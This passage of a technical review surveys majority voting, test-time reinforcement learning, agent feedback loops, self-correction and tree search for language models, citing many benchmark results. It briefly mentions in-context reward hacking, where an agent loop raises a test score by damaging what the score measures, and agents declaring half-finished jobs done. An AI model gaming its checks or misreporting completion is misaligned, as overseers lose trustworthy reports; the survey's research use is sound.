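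Polling different models removes only part of the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that accurate models do so more often than inaccurate ones. On a test of Colombian law described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

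### Selection or an estimate

Majority voting fits the definition of selection because, given 40 answers, it returns one and discards the other 39. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* equates voting with best-of-n, using the vote count as the score.

Voting scores an answer by how many candidates in the pool agree on it, so an answer considered alone always has exactly one vote. A repair of the median function, by contrast, passes or fails its tests whatever other repairs exist. Wang and colleagues describe the count as "marginalizing out" the reasoning. The probability that a model gives a certain answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains of thought that end in it. There are too many chains to list, so the vote estimates these sums from a random sample and returns the answer with the largest estimate. Sampling candidates would be unnecessary if the network could output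 its answer probabilities directly.

Reading the vote as an estimate of the model's most common answer explains why voting never finds rare answers. On the AIME problem that Gemini answered correctly once in 200 samples, self-checking found the right answer and the vote did not. More samples would only have made the vote more likely to return a wrong answer. By Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, finding an answer that comes up once in 200 samples amounts to 7.6 bits, while returning one that the model already gives 40% of the time amounts to 1.3 bits, however many samples go into the vote.

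Majority voting counts as selection in terms of side effects, because the losing answers are discarded without being acted on. It is weak as optimization, since at best it reliably returns the model's most probable answer. One advantage is that sampling more answers can't produce one that fools a verifier, because voting doesn't use one.

### Voting with reasoning models

Voting still helps reasoning models, even though they make fewer errors for a vote to correct. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 512 votes raised the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 91.8% to 97.0% on the AIME 2025 competition. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved from 58.1% to 69.6% on HMMT, a harder competition. Gains like these require much more computation. Raising Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME took 511 additional samples per question and 100 million additional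 tokens.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolates the effect of reasoning on the vote by using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long chain of thought. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so differences in training cannot explain the results. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. For the larger model on MATH problems, reasoning raised this rate from 30% to 49%, and the rate rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. It also rose among problems that the model repeatedly got wrong in both modes.

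More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%. These are the problems where the spread of wrong answers matters, so the two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning. Reasoning models gained fewer points (1.1 against 3.5) only because they had fewer errors to begin with.

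In November 2026, Ma and Zhang's *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems. A majority vote among 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and the samples included a right answer 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the right answer in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect verifier choosing from the same samples would have failed on most of those questions.

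Ma and Zhang also looked for evidence reliable enough to overrule the vote. They drew eight more answers from the same model and replaced the original winner if enough of them agreed on a different answer. The winner was almost never replaced, and never when seven of the eight had to agree. They then had the model write eight programs to solve each problem and ran them. Replacing the winner when at least six programs agreed on a different answer corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. A more accurate second model could also improve a weaker model's vote, but using the better model alone worked at least as well in these tests.

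These models were fairly small, and the evidence on larger ones is more limited and concerns agreement more than voting itself. Bahuguna cites a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered financial questions correctly about nine times in ten. In 60% of the errors, the model gave largely consistent answers to reworded versions of the question, so a vote over those versions would mostly have returned the same wrong answers.

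### Weighting the votes

Giving more weight to samples in which the model was more confident did not improve majority voting on GSM8K when Wang and colleagues tested it in 2022. They weighted each vote by the probability the model assigned to the whole output, adjusted for length. The weighted vote scored 74.1%, against 74.4% for the plain one, because the model assigned almost the same probability to its right and wrong solutions.

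Fu and colleagues measure confidence at each token in the chain of thought by averaging the negative log probabilities of the few most probable next tokens. This average is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, because the alternatives are then very improbable. One version of the score averages these values over the last 2,048 tokens. Another uses the least confident stretches, so one low-confidence passage can lower the score of an otherwise fluent solution.

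Weighting votes by average confidence made almost no difference in the experiments. The gains came from filtering, which drops most of the samples before the vote. Keeping only the most confident tenth raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025, but lowered it from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT, where wrong solutions also received high confidence scores. A version that stops low-confidence samples midway, and stops sampling once the remaining votes agree, used 84.7% fewer tokens on AIME and scored 97.9%.

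Althoubi later ran 280 comparisons of confidence-weighted methods with a plain vote over eight samples, and none showed a significant improvement. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. Althoubi did not test filtering, so the result does not contradict the gains Fu and colleagues found with it.

The model's confidence in its final answer is an especially poor guide. Bahuguna found that in samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question, the model still typically assigned its chosen option a probability hundreds of millions of times higher than that of the next option. The chain of thought has apparently determined the answer before the model writes it, so the probability reflects that commitment more than the strength of the reasoning.

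### When answers are free text

Counting votes requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. Wang and colleagues limited self-consistency to questions with a fixed set of answers, but suggested that it could extend to open text given a good measure of agreement. Eight repairs of the median function will rarely match character for character, so each would usually get only one vote. A program could instead run all eight on the same lists and group those that return the same results. This comparison would still miss faults that those lists don't reveal, such as scrambling the caller's data.

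When the outputs are summaries or advice, voting requires another model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. This checks agreement, not truth, so it misses errors that the samples share. Tan and colleagues (2025), whose work Althoubi describes, studied questions on which 15 samples agreed in meaning and were all wrong. A detector that looks for differences in meaning scored 0.46 on these errors, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.88 on errors where the samples disagreed.

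### Training on the majority answer

The answer that wins a vote can also serve as a label for training the network. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning). They sampled 64 answers to each unlabelled question and treated the most frequent one as correct. They then trained the network on 32 of the samples, rewarding those that matched the majority answer, and repeated the process with the updated network. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA Diamond. On several mathematics benchmarks, single answers from the trained model were more accurate than the original model's majority vote.

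That is surprising, because early in training on AIME only 37% of the majority labels were right. But 92% of the rewards were right, because a wrong answer that differs from a wrong label still correctly gets no reward. The most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the samples, so most wrong answers did not match the wrong label.

This protection depends on errors being scattered. On the earlier question, where 30% of samples are right and 45% share one wrong answer, training would reward the 45% and withhold reward from the 30%. Only the remaining 25%, which are wrong and go unrewarded, would get the correct signal. The next round of samples would contain more of the shared wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a false but popular answer gains votes from round to round in this way, and proposes checking answers with tools before rewarding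 them. The loop resembles control, since each update changes the network and the next vote guides the next update, but its feedback comes from the network's own answers, so it cannot detect when the most common answer is wrong.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training. Across three models, they classed 21.6% of problems as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned. Most of the benefit came from more reliable answers on problems the models could already solve. Degradation was most common in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, where it affected 53.8% of MATH problems. Some of these must be partial losses, because the model's overall score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Qwen3-4B, which started out stronger, degraded on only 0.8%.

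On the problems that Llama lost or never solved, the right answer initially received about 58% of the votes, but almost none by the last third of training. Once a wrong majority had formed, the right answer rarely replaced it. Lin and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no labels, which is that the winning answer changes often while the outcome is still open, then stops changing. They used this sign to reduce rewards on contested problems, give some credit to minority answers, and skip updates where a wrong majority had probably formed. With these changes, Qwen2.5-7B scored 24.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 15.6% under ordinary TTRL.

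## Experiments on agents that act, observe and correct

When all of a model's samples share an error, a vote among them returns that error. A failed test or a search result can expose it because the information comes from outside the model. The agent loop is the standard way to give the model such information.

### The loop and its parts

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) wrote the loop in a form that later work still uses. At step t, the agent has a context c_t = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_t), which lists every observation o and action a so far. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on this list, a_t ~ π(a_t | c_t). The environment returns a new observation, the software adds it to the context, and the cycle repeats. For the median function, o₁ is the code with its error report, a₁ is the first edit, and o₂ is the message that a test expected 2.5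 and got 3.5.

The parts of a feedback loop have standard names in control engineering, and most of them have a counterpart here.

| Part | Thermostat | Agent repairing the median function |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 20 °C on the dial | The instruction, and the tests that stand in for it |
| Sensor | Thermometer | The program that runs the tests |
| Error signal | 20 minus the reading | The messages from failed tests |
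| Correction rule | Heater on if the room is too cold | Whatever the model writes next |
| Actuator | Heater switch | The command that edits the file |

The agent's target fits the thermostat comparison least well because it is a sentence. The tests cover only part of the sentence's meaning, so the error signal can be zero while the function still scrambles the caller's list. A loop can even raise the measured score by damaging what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call in-context reward hacking. The correction rule also differs from a thermostat's. An engineer can predict what a thermostat will do at 18 °C, but the model's reply to "expected 2.5, got 3.5" is sampled randomly and may differ between runs. The model may also write a page of plans before it acts, whereas a thermostat only compares two numbers.

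Researchers also disagree about which part is the controller. Zhang and colleagues gave that role to the harness. In *CyberCorrect*, Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) treat the model as the "plant", the thing being controlled, like the room a thermostat heats. Their controller is a program that writes correction prompts. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of models that help run physical systems, treats the model's mistakes as an outside disturbance. All three descriptions fit working systems, so the vocabulary is more useful for deciding what to measure than for classifying the model.

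### Why single-pass generation is open-loop

In single-pass generation, each token depends on all the earlier ones, but the model wrote those tokens itself, so they don't provide feedback from the outside world. A navigator using dead reckoning has the same problem. They compute each position from the previous one and the ship's speed and heading, so they can't detect a current pushing the ship sideways.

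*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition that precisely distinguishes single-pass generation from an agent loop. The state of the system is the text so far. At each step, an outside input adds a token or, if the input is empty, the model samples one. In single-pass generation, the input stays empty after the prompt ends, while in an agent loop, tool results keep arriving as input.

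A model can't learn from reasoning alone that someone has moved a file, however long its chain of thought, but it can catch an arithmetic mistake because everything it needs for the check is already in the text.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each step has a 2% chance of error, and any uncorrected error ruins the task. An agent that never checks its work succeeds with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If it notices and repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.4% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the probability of success rises to 0.996⁵⁰, or 82%. That probability still falls as tasks get longer, though more slowly than without repair, and reaches 37% at 250 steps.

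The calculation assumes that the agent never changes a correct step to a wrong one. If it spoils 1% of its correct steps, the success rate over 50 steps falls from 82% to 50%. If it spoils 2%, the rate falls to 30%, and the agent would do better not to check at all.

It also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. A well-known argument makes the same assumption about tokens to conclude that, with a 1% error rate per token, only 37% of 100-token texts are correct. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes this, arguing that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, that grammar and context nearly determine the rest, and that later text often revises earlier text. An agent's steps are probably just as uneven. Choosing the wrong file to edit can make a repair fail, while listing the contents of a folder almost never goes wrong.

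Still, very long tasks leave little room for uncorrected errors. For an even chance of finishing a million steps, an agent must keep its rate of uncorrected errors below one in a million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that finished such a task, and treats error correction as what lets long processes scale. The paper's examples of error correction include majority votes among complete programs, so it uses the term for selection as well as feedback.

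### ReAct and Reflexion

ReAct let the model write "thoughts" between its actions. A thought adds to the context for later steps but doesn't affect the environment or return an observation. Yao and colleagues tested this in 2022 with PaLM-540B, giving it a few worked examples and no further training. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best of six prompts with thoughts succeeded in 71% of 134 games, compared with 45% for the best prompt with actions alone. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the success rate was 40% with thoughts and 30% without, while human experts reached 60%.

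Both agents received observations after every action, so the difference between these numbers measures the value of the thoughts, although people often cite the numbers as evidence for feedback. When Yao and colleagues limited the thoughts to remarks on the state of the environment and what remained to be done, the best result in ALFWorld fell to 53%.

The comparison that does vary feedback gave mixed results. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, an agent that could search Wikipedia answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% for a model using chain-of-thought reasoning without search. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, the agent scored 60.9% and the model without search scored 56.3%. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the HotpotQA failures. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures without search and none of the failures with it. However,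 the agent made more reasoning errors and often got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of its failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

The best scores came from using selection first and then control. On FEVER, the system took a vote among the answers from 21 chains of thought and started the search agent only if no answer got at least half the votes. This method scored 64.6%.

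A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributed ReAct's success in ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms disrupted the results. The dispute matters less for current systems because it concerns prompting, and developers have since trained models to act in loops.

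*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a slower loop around ReAct's. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short diagnosis, the environment resets, and the next attempt begins with the latest diagnoses in the model's context. In one game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from the desk where the lamp stood, then looked for a lamp elsewhere and failed. In its diagnosis, it noted where the lamp was, and its second attempt succeeded.

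With this method, the agent completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld games within 12 rounds. The version without notes also got fresh attempts but stopped improving after six or seven, so retrying does not explain the whole gain. Because the reset erases everything from a failed attempt except the note, the outer loop is close to a search over whole attempts, as in agents that return to saved states.

In programming, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 80% to 91%. The model wrote its own tests, and the computer ran them. Shinn and colleagues separated the ingredients on 50 hard problems in the language Rust:

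| | Without written reflection | With written reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Without running tests | 60% | 52% |
| With tests | 60% | 68% |

Reflection helped only when the model had test results to reflect on. Without them, it couldn't identify correct programs and kept editing them. The differences are small, since eight points is four problems, but the pattern recurs in larger experiments.

A model's own tests can also pass incorrect programs. On the MBPP benchmark, Reflexion scored three points below plain GPT-4, and 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval. In WebShop, Reflexion showed no improvement after four rounds. The task required varied search queries, and the model's notes did not help it produce them.

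### Revision without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested self-correction without any outside feedback. A model answered a question, reviewed its own answer, and answered again. On a sample of 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, because being asked to review its answer led it toward other plausible options.

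When the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when to stop, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. That procedure can't lower accuracy, because it never revises a correct answer. Huang and colleagues pointed out that several earlier successes had also relied on knowing the correct answers, including Reflexion's on HotpotQA.

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) used published GPT-4 totals to work out how many right answers revision spoiled. The first round reduced the number of right answers from 191 to 183 out of 200, so it spoiled eight more answers than it fixed. Since only nine answers were wrong to begin with, it must have spoiled between eight and 17. A model that is right more often at first has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose, and this is the core of the rule for when revision improves accuracy.

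The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no general success in self-correction when models prompt themselves for feedback. It found that correction worked with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training in self-correction, or on unusually suitable tasks.

Newer models do better, mainly on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models a second pass with no outside information. One task was SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values are hard to find but can be checked by substitution alone. Another task was the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions.

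| Model | SAT, before and after | HLE, before and after | HLE answers fixed | HLE answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 97.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

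The last two columns are shares of all questions. On SAT, no model changed more than 2.1% from right to wrong. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% right at first, then abandoned about three-quarters of those correct answers (8.5% of all questions). Its total score still rose, but the second pass seems to have reshuffled its answers more than corrected them. Stav and colleagues didn't compare the second pass with a vote or a longer first attempt, so some of the gains may come from extra computation alone.

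Revision can still do more harm than good when checking an answer takes as much knowledge as solving the problem. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science problems, five models without reasoning training improved 233 answers and worsened 342 when they revised their work. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticized an error that wasn't there.

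Training for reasoning seems to have taught models to correct mistakes during their first answer. Gemini Pro gained least from a second pass on HLE, and Stav and colleagues suggest that such a model may already correct itself as it reasons. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and let them continue. Every model recovered some of the time, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy. Two non-reasoning models recovered about as well as the reasoning model QwQ on MATH problems, so the ability doesn't depend on reasoning training alone. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models overlook errors in their own text that they catch when a user presents them, and that adding the word "Wait" often prompts the correction.

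According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study by Li found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do, because stronger models' errors are deeper. This suggests that better reasoning reduces the number of errors, but that models still need outside feedback to correct those that remain.

However, outside information has to be reliable to help. When Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems from a weaker model, Mistral, Llama's accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When Mistral received Llama's solutions, its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

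Wu and colleagues tried to build better feedback from the model's own outputs. Their detector combines agreement among five samples, stated confidence, and a check on each reasoning step. The controller then prompts the model to make a specific repair, and the system restores the previous version if the detector's error score gets worse. With GPT-4, accuracy on 440 problems rose from 58.4% to 79.8%, while simply prompting the model to reconsider reached only 61.2%. Each faulty problem contained one planted error, which suits a detector built to locate errors. On ordinary MATH problems, the gain was smaller, from 51.8% to 59.6%. The paper also reports a low rate of "overshoot", meaning corrections that make things worse. But it measures overshoot with the detector's own score, so harmful changes that the detector misses aren't counted.

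### What control theory has proved

Control theorists first ask which outputs a system's inputs can produce, then how to steer it. For a language model, an output is reachable from a given starting text if some prompt produces it. Bhargava and colleagues proved a limit on reachability for a single layer of self-attention, the operation that passes information between tokens.

The proof uses the fact that such a layer outputs a weighted average, which splits into a part due to the fixed text and a part due to the prompt. The prompt has to cancel any component of the output the fixed text would produce alone that is perpendicular to the desired direction. Each prompt token can contribute at most γ, so if this component is longer than kγ, no prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output. The value of γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text, and an assumed cap on the size of the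 prompt's vectors. The theorem covers only one layer, not a whole network, and it cannot show that an output is reachable.

For whole networks, Bhargava and colleagues relied on experiments with Llama and Falcon models of 7 to 40 billion parameters. Given a snippet of Wikipedia, a prompt of at most ten tokens could make the word that actually came next the model's top choice 97% of the time. When the target was drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking of tokens, this worked 46% of the time for Falcon-7B. An optimization program found these prompts by trying many candidates. Each prompt was complete before the model wrote anything, so the study covers what a fixed input can achieve without feedback during the task. The researchers left chain of thought and tool use to future work.

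In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to conversations with any generative model. Their guarantee assumes only that the measured property, such as the formality of a reply, is bounded, so that its values fall into a finite number N of bins. To find, with confidence 1 − δ, every bin that has probability at least p, it is enough to sample log(δ/N)/log(1 − p) conversations, or N if that is larger. With ten bins and p and δ both at 5%, this is 104 conversations. A model is controllable if a user can reach the desired values from every starting prompt. Cheng and colleagues found that models were seldom controllable, even on simple tasks.

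This doesn't contradict the 97% figure. Bhargava and colleagues searched for the best string for one starting text and one target word, while Cheng and colleagues sampled inputs from a chosen distribution and required success from all starting points. The guarantee from Cheng and colleagues depends on that distribution, so an "unreachable" value may just be one that the sampled inputs rarely produce.

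Other work uses stability theory, the study of whether a system stays near its target. *When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys attempts to analyse a model's internal activations in this way. For physical systems, *Large Language Models in the Loop* describes guarantees that hold if the model's errors stay within a known bound. It also describes filters that block unsafe commands. The error bound is an assumption, and it is the hardest part to establish for a model that can write anything.

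Zhang and colleagues call an agent's run stable if its expected distance from the goal never increases from one step to the next. For the median function, the number of failing tests could serve as the distance, though this count can be misleading when work is unfinished, as it is in tree search. They offer the definition as a conceptual tool. No theorem in this literature shows that a language-model agent will converge on a goal stated in words.

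### Losing track of the world

A controller that can't observe everything at once must estimate the rest. A language-model agent keeps this estimate in its context or in written notes. If the estimate is wrong, accurate feedback about the latest action may not be enough to correct it.

*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) measured how accurately agents track state in three simulated environments where a program tracked the true state at every step. The agent wrote down its own version of the state after each action, so the researchers could compare the two. In a puzzle about moving objects between rooms and containers, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with a state size of 5 and never with 20 or more. Across all three environments, in 71–78% of the failed runs examined near the point of collapse, the agent's record had become mostly wrong before its first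 invalid action, typically two steps earlier.

That order suggests, but doesn't prove, that the bad record caused the bad action. It is less certain that success generally collapses this sharply. Song and Cai chose the puzzle for their main tests partly because success dropped steeply in a pilot, and both models were small. The design also limited correction, because a separate check looked for invalid actions but couldn't block them or change the agent's notes.

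In *ReAcTree*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 long household tasks with the model Qwen 2.5 72B. The ReAct loop completed 26% of the tasks, and 31% when a program kept a list of where the agent had seen each object. Splitting each task into subgoals, each with its own short context, raised success to 48% without the list and 61% with it. The researchers preferred subgoals to tree search because some actions, such as slicing an apple, can't be undone.

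*The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), lists typical failures on tasks that last hours. Agents forget an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift away from the goal. In control terms, these are faults in the state estimate, the error signal and the target, respectively. Unlike a thermostat's setting, which stays fixed until someone changes it, an agent's target is a passage of text that competes for influence with everything the agent has read since.

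### What can happen within a step

All these experiments change the information the model receives between actions, but they don't count the options it considers before each action. As with best-of-n, a submission gets the same test result whether it was the model's first idea or one it chose after comparing several.

The ALFWorld results do not rule out that the model compared alternatives. The gain there came from the thoughts, and a thought about where to find a lamp may follow one idea or weigh several. Reflexion's ablation does not rule it out either, because removing the tests took away information about the program but left the model able to compare alternatives in writing.

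An agent that depends strongly on feedback may still be searching. A chess program examines thousands of continuations before every move, yet it would soon play badly if it no longer received its opponent's replies.

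## Experiments on tree search over reasoning steps and actions

A chess program can compare continuations before each move because it can list the legal moves, score a position and reset the board in memory. Tree search on text needs the same three abilities. The software around a language model keeps several unfinished solutions, prompts the model to extend some of them, and uses scores to choose which to extend next.

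### Nodes, proposals and scores

Each unfinished solution is a node of the tree, and its possible continuations are its children. In a reasoning task, a node contains the question and the steps so far. An agent's node also contains its actions and what it observed after each one.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early example, used the Game of 24 as its main test. The player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one possible first step is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. From that node, 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24 solves the puzzle.

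GPT-4 listed several possible next equations in a single reply, which helped it avoid duplicates. For longer steps, such as a plan for an essay, the researchers drew independent samples, because these already differ enough. The size of a step is a design choice, somewhere between a single token, which is too small to judge, and a whole book, which is too long for the model to write coherently in one step.

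GPT-4 also scored the nodes, rating each set of remaining numbers three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" after trying a few combinations or finding that the numbers were too small. Other systems score nodes with a process reward model or by running tests.

### Choosing the next node

Breadth-first search extends every node it has kept at one depth, scores all the children, keeps the best few, and moves one step deeper. It never returns to a node it has dropped. Depth-first search follows the most promising branch until it finishes or its score falls too low, then backs up and tries the next one.

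Monte Carlo tree search grows the tree one attempt at a time. Each attempt walks down from the root to a node at the edge of the tree, adds children there, and continues from one of them to an end point. The result then updates the average score of every node along the path. On the way down, the search picks the child s of parent p with the highest value of

V(s) + w√(ln N(p) / N(s)).

V(s) is the average score of the attempts that went through s, and N is the number of attempts through a node. The second term of this upper confidence bound (UCB) rule is a bonus for rarely visited nodes, and the constant w sets its size.

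Suppose the search has made ten attempts at repairing the median function, starting from three different first edits, with w = 1 and the share of tests passed as the score:

| First edit | Attempts | Average score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.52 |
| B | 3 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.68 |
| C | 1 | 0.70 | 1.52 | 2.22 |

The search tries C next, although C has the lowest average, because a single attempt is weak evidence. If the new attempt scores 0.30, C's average drops to 0.50 and its total to 1.59. B now has the highest total, 1.69, so the search tries B next.

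### Searching over thoughts

Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles. A single chain of thought solved 4% of them, and a majority vote over 100 chains solved 9%. Breadth-first search solved 74% when it kept five nodes per step and 45% when it kept one. Choosing the best of 100 independent chains for each puzzle would still have solved only 49%. About 60% of the chains had already failed after their first equation, and a single chain has no mechanism for revising that equation.

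Yao and colleagues report that the tree search cost $0.74 per puzzle and 100 chains cost $0.47. This difference is hard to interpret because they also report that the tree search used fewer tokens. On GSM8K, where GPT-4 was already strong, a simple version of the method raised accuracy only from 86% to 90%.

They also tested whether proposing steps or scoring them mattered more. The search solved 64% of the puzzles when GPT-4 proposed steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 scored them, but 31% with the roles reversed. In this game, the quality of the proposals therefore limited the search more than the quality of the scoring, the opposite of what most of the best-of-n experiments found. This makes sense because a few calculations are often enough to check whether two or three numbers can make 24.

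RAP ("reasoning via planning") added Monte Carlo tree search and a world model, which predicts what an action will do. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested it on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking coloured blocks. One prompt had LLaMA-33B, a small open model, judge possible moves, and another had it describe the blocks after each move. With 20 search rounds, RAP solved 88% of the four-move puzzles and 42% of the six-move ones. When the same model made ten attempts at each puzzle without search, at least one plan was correct for only 7% of the four-move puzzles and 0% of the six-move ones.

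Much of this gain depended on task-specific help. A program listed the legal moves, and part of the score counted how many of the goal's conditions the predicted position met. In Hao and colleagues' ablation, removing that count cut success from 88% to 46%, and a search guided only by the model's own evaluation of each step reached 14%. On GSM8K, where no such count is available, RAP scored 48.6% with ten rounds of search, barely above the 46.8% from a majority vote over ten samples.

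### Searching over actions

In Tree of Thoughts and RAP, everything after the question comes from the model. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) instead carries out each candidate action and stores the real observation in the new node. In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) built it from ReAct's loop, Monte Carlo tree search, and written reflections on failed attempts. A node's first score combines the model's rating with how often the model proposed the same action.

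On 100 HotpotQA questions, GPT-3.5 answered 32% correctly in a ReAct loop, 42% with the best of 250 loops, and 63% with LATS. The test environment told every agent whether its answer was right, so the 63% measures how often the search reached a right answer, not whether it could have recognized one. The HumanEval programming benchmark is a cleaner test because the model had to choose a program using tests it had written itself. LATS raised GPT-3.5's score on it from 56.9% with ReAct to 83.8%. With GPT-4, LATS scored 92.7%, only slightly better than Reflexion's 91.0%. In the WebShop store, LATS completed 19 of 50 purchases, compared with 16 for the best of 30 ReAct loops.

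Searches like these use many tokens. When LATS succeeded on a HotpotQA question, it had used 173,290 tokens on average. Zhou and colleagues measured 176,500 for a version of RAP and 210,215 for a version of Tree of Thoughts on the same questions.

*SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) applied tree search to whole software projects. An agent could search, plan, edit and run tests, while a second model rated each state from −100 to 100 and explained the rating. When the search returned to a node, the agent received the explanations from earlier attempts there. Without them, it tended to repeat almost the same action. At the end, several model instances debated up to five finished repairs and chose one.

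On SWE-bench Lite, the search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 25.7% to 31.0%, and the average gain across five models was about five points. The often-quoted 23% improvement is the average of each gain divided by the new score. Dividing by the baseline score, as is usual, gives about 30%. The search could take up to 100 steps per issue, while the baseline was a single run of the same agent, so the comparison does not show how well several independent runs would have done.

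### Scores for unfinished work

A wrong score for a partial solution can do more damage than a wrong score for a finished one, because the search may abandon every solution that could have been built on it. In Yao and colleagues' experiments on small crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes declared a correctly filled board impossible because it mistook a rare word such as "agend" for a typing error. When the search kept boards that GPT-4 judged impossible, it found three solutions that the original search had missed, but it did worse overall because it wasted steps on hopeless boards.

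SWE-Search had a similar problem at first. Its rating model gave low scores to an agent that was correctly looking for more files, because this had not fixed anything yet. Antoniades and colleagues reduced the problem by writing separate rating instructions for searching, planning and editing. When the search had found a correct repair, the ratings still picked it only 73% of the time, and the final debate picked it 84%.

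LATS scores each action only after its result arrives, so the model's score can take an error message or a web page into account. Removing this score lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 63% to 37%.

### Too many continuations

A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, but a line of reasoning can continue with almost any sentence. All these systems therefore consider only a few proposed steps at each node. Even so, five proposals at each of seven steps make 78,125 possible paths, and LATS followed at most 50. The search also cannot find a step the model never proposes. DeepSeek gave the size of the search space as one reason for abandoning tree search.

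Another approach branches only where it matters most. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. On the BrowseComp benchmark, about 78% of failures began with a wrong early choice of direction. Their system, HypoSearch, writes up to five hypotheses at such a point, explores each in a separate branch with a limited budget, and compares the evidence before going on. With Qwen3.5-122B, it scored 60.0% on a small version of the benchmark, against 46.7% for a single run and 58.3% for the best of five. All the published scores on that test are consistent with a set of 60 questions, which would make the lead over best-of-five a single question. The reduction in tool calls is more convincing. With another model, HypoSearch used 35% fewer than a vote among five runs.

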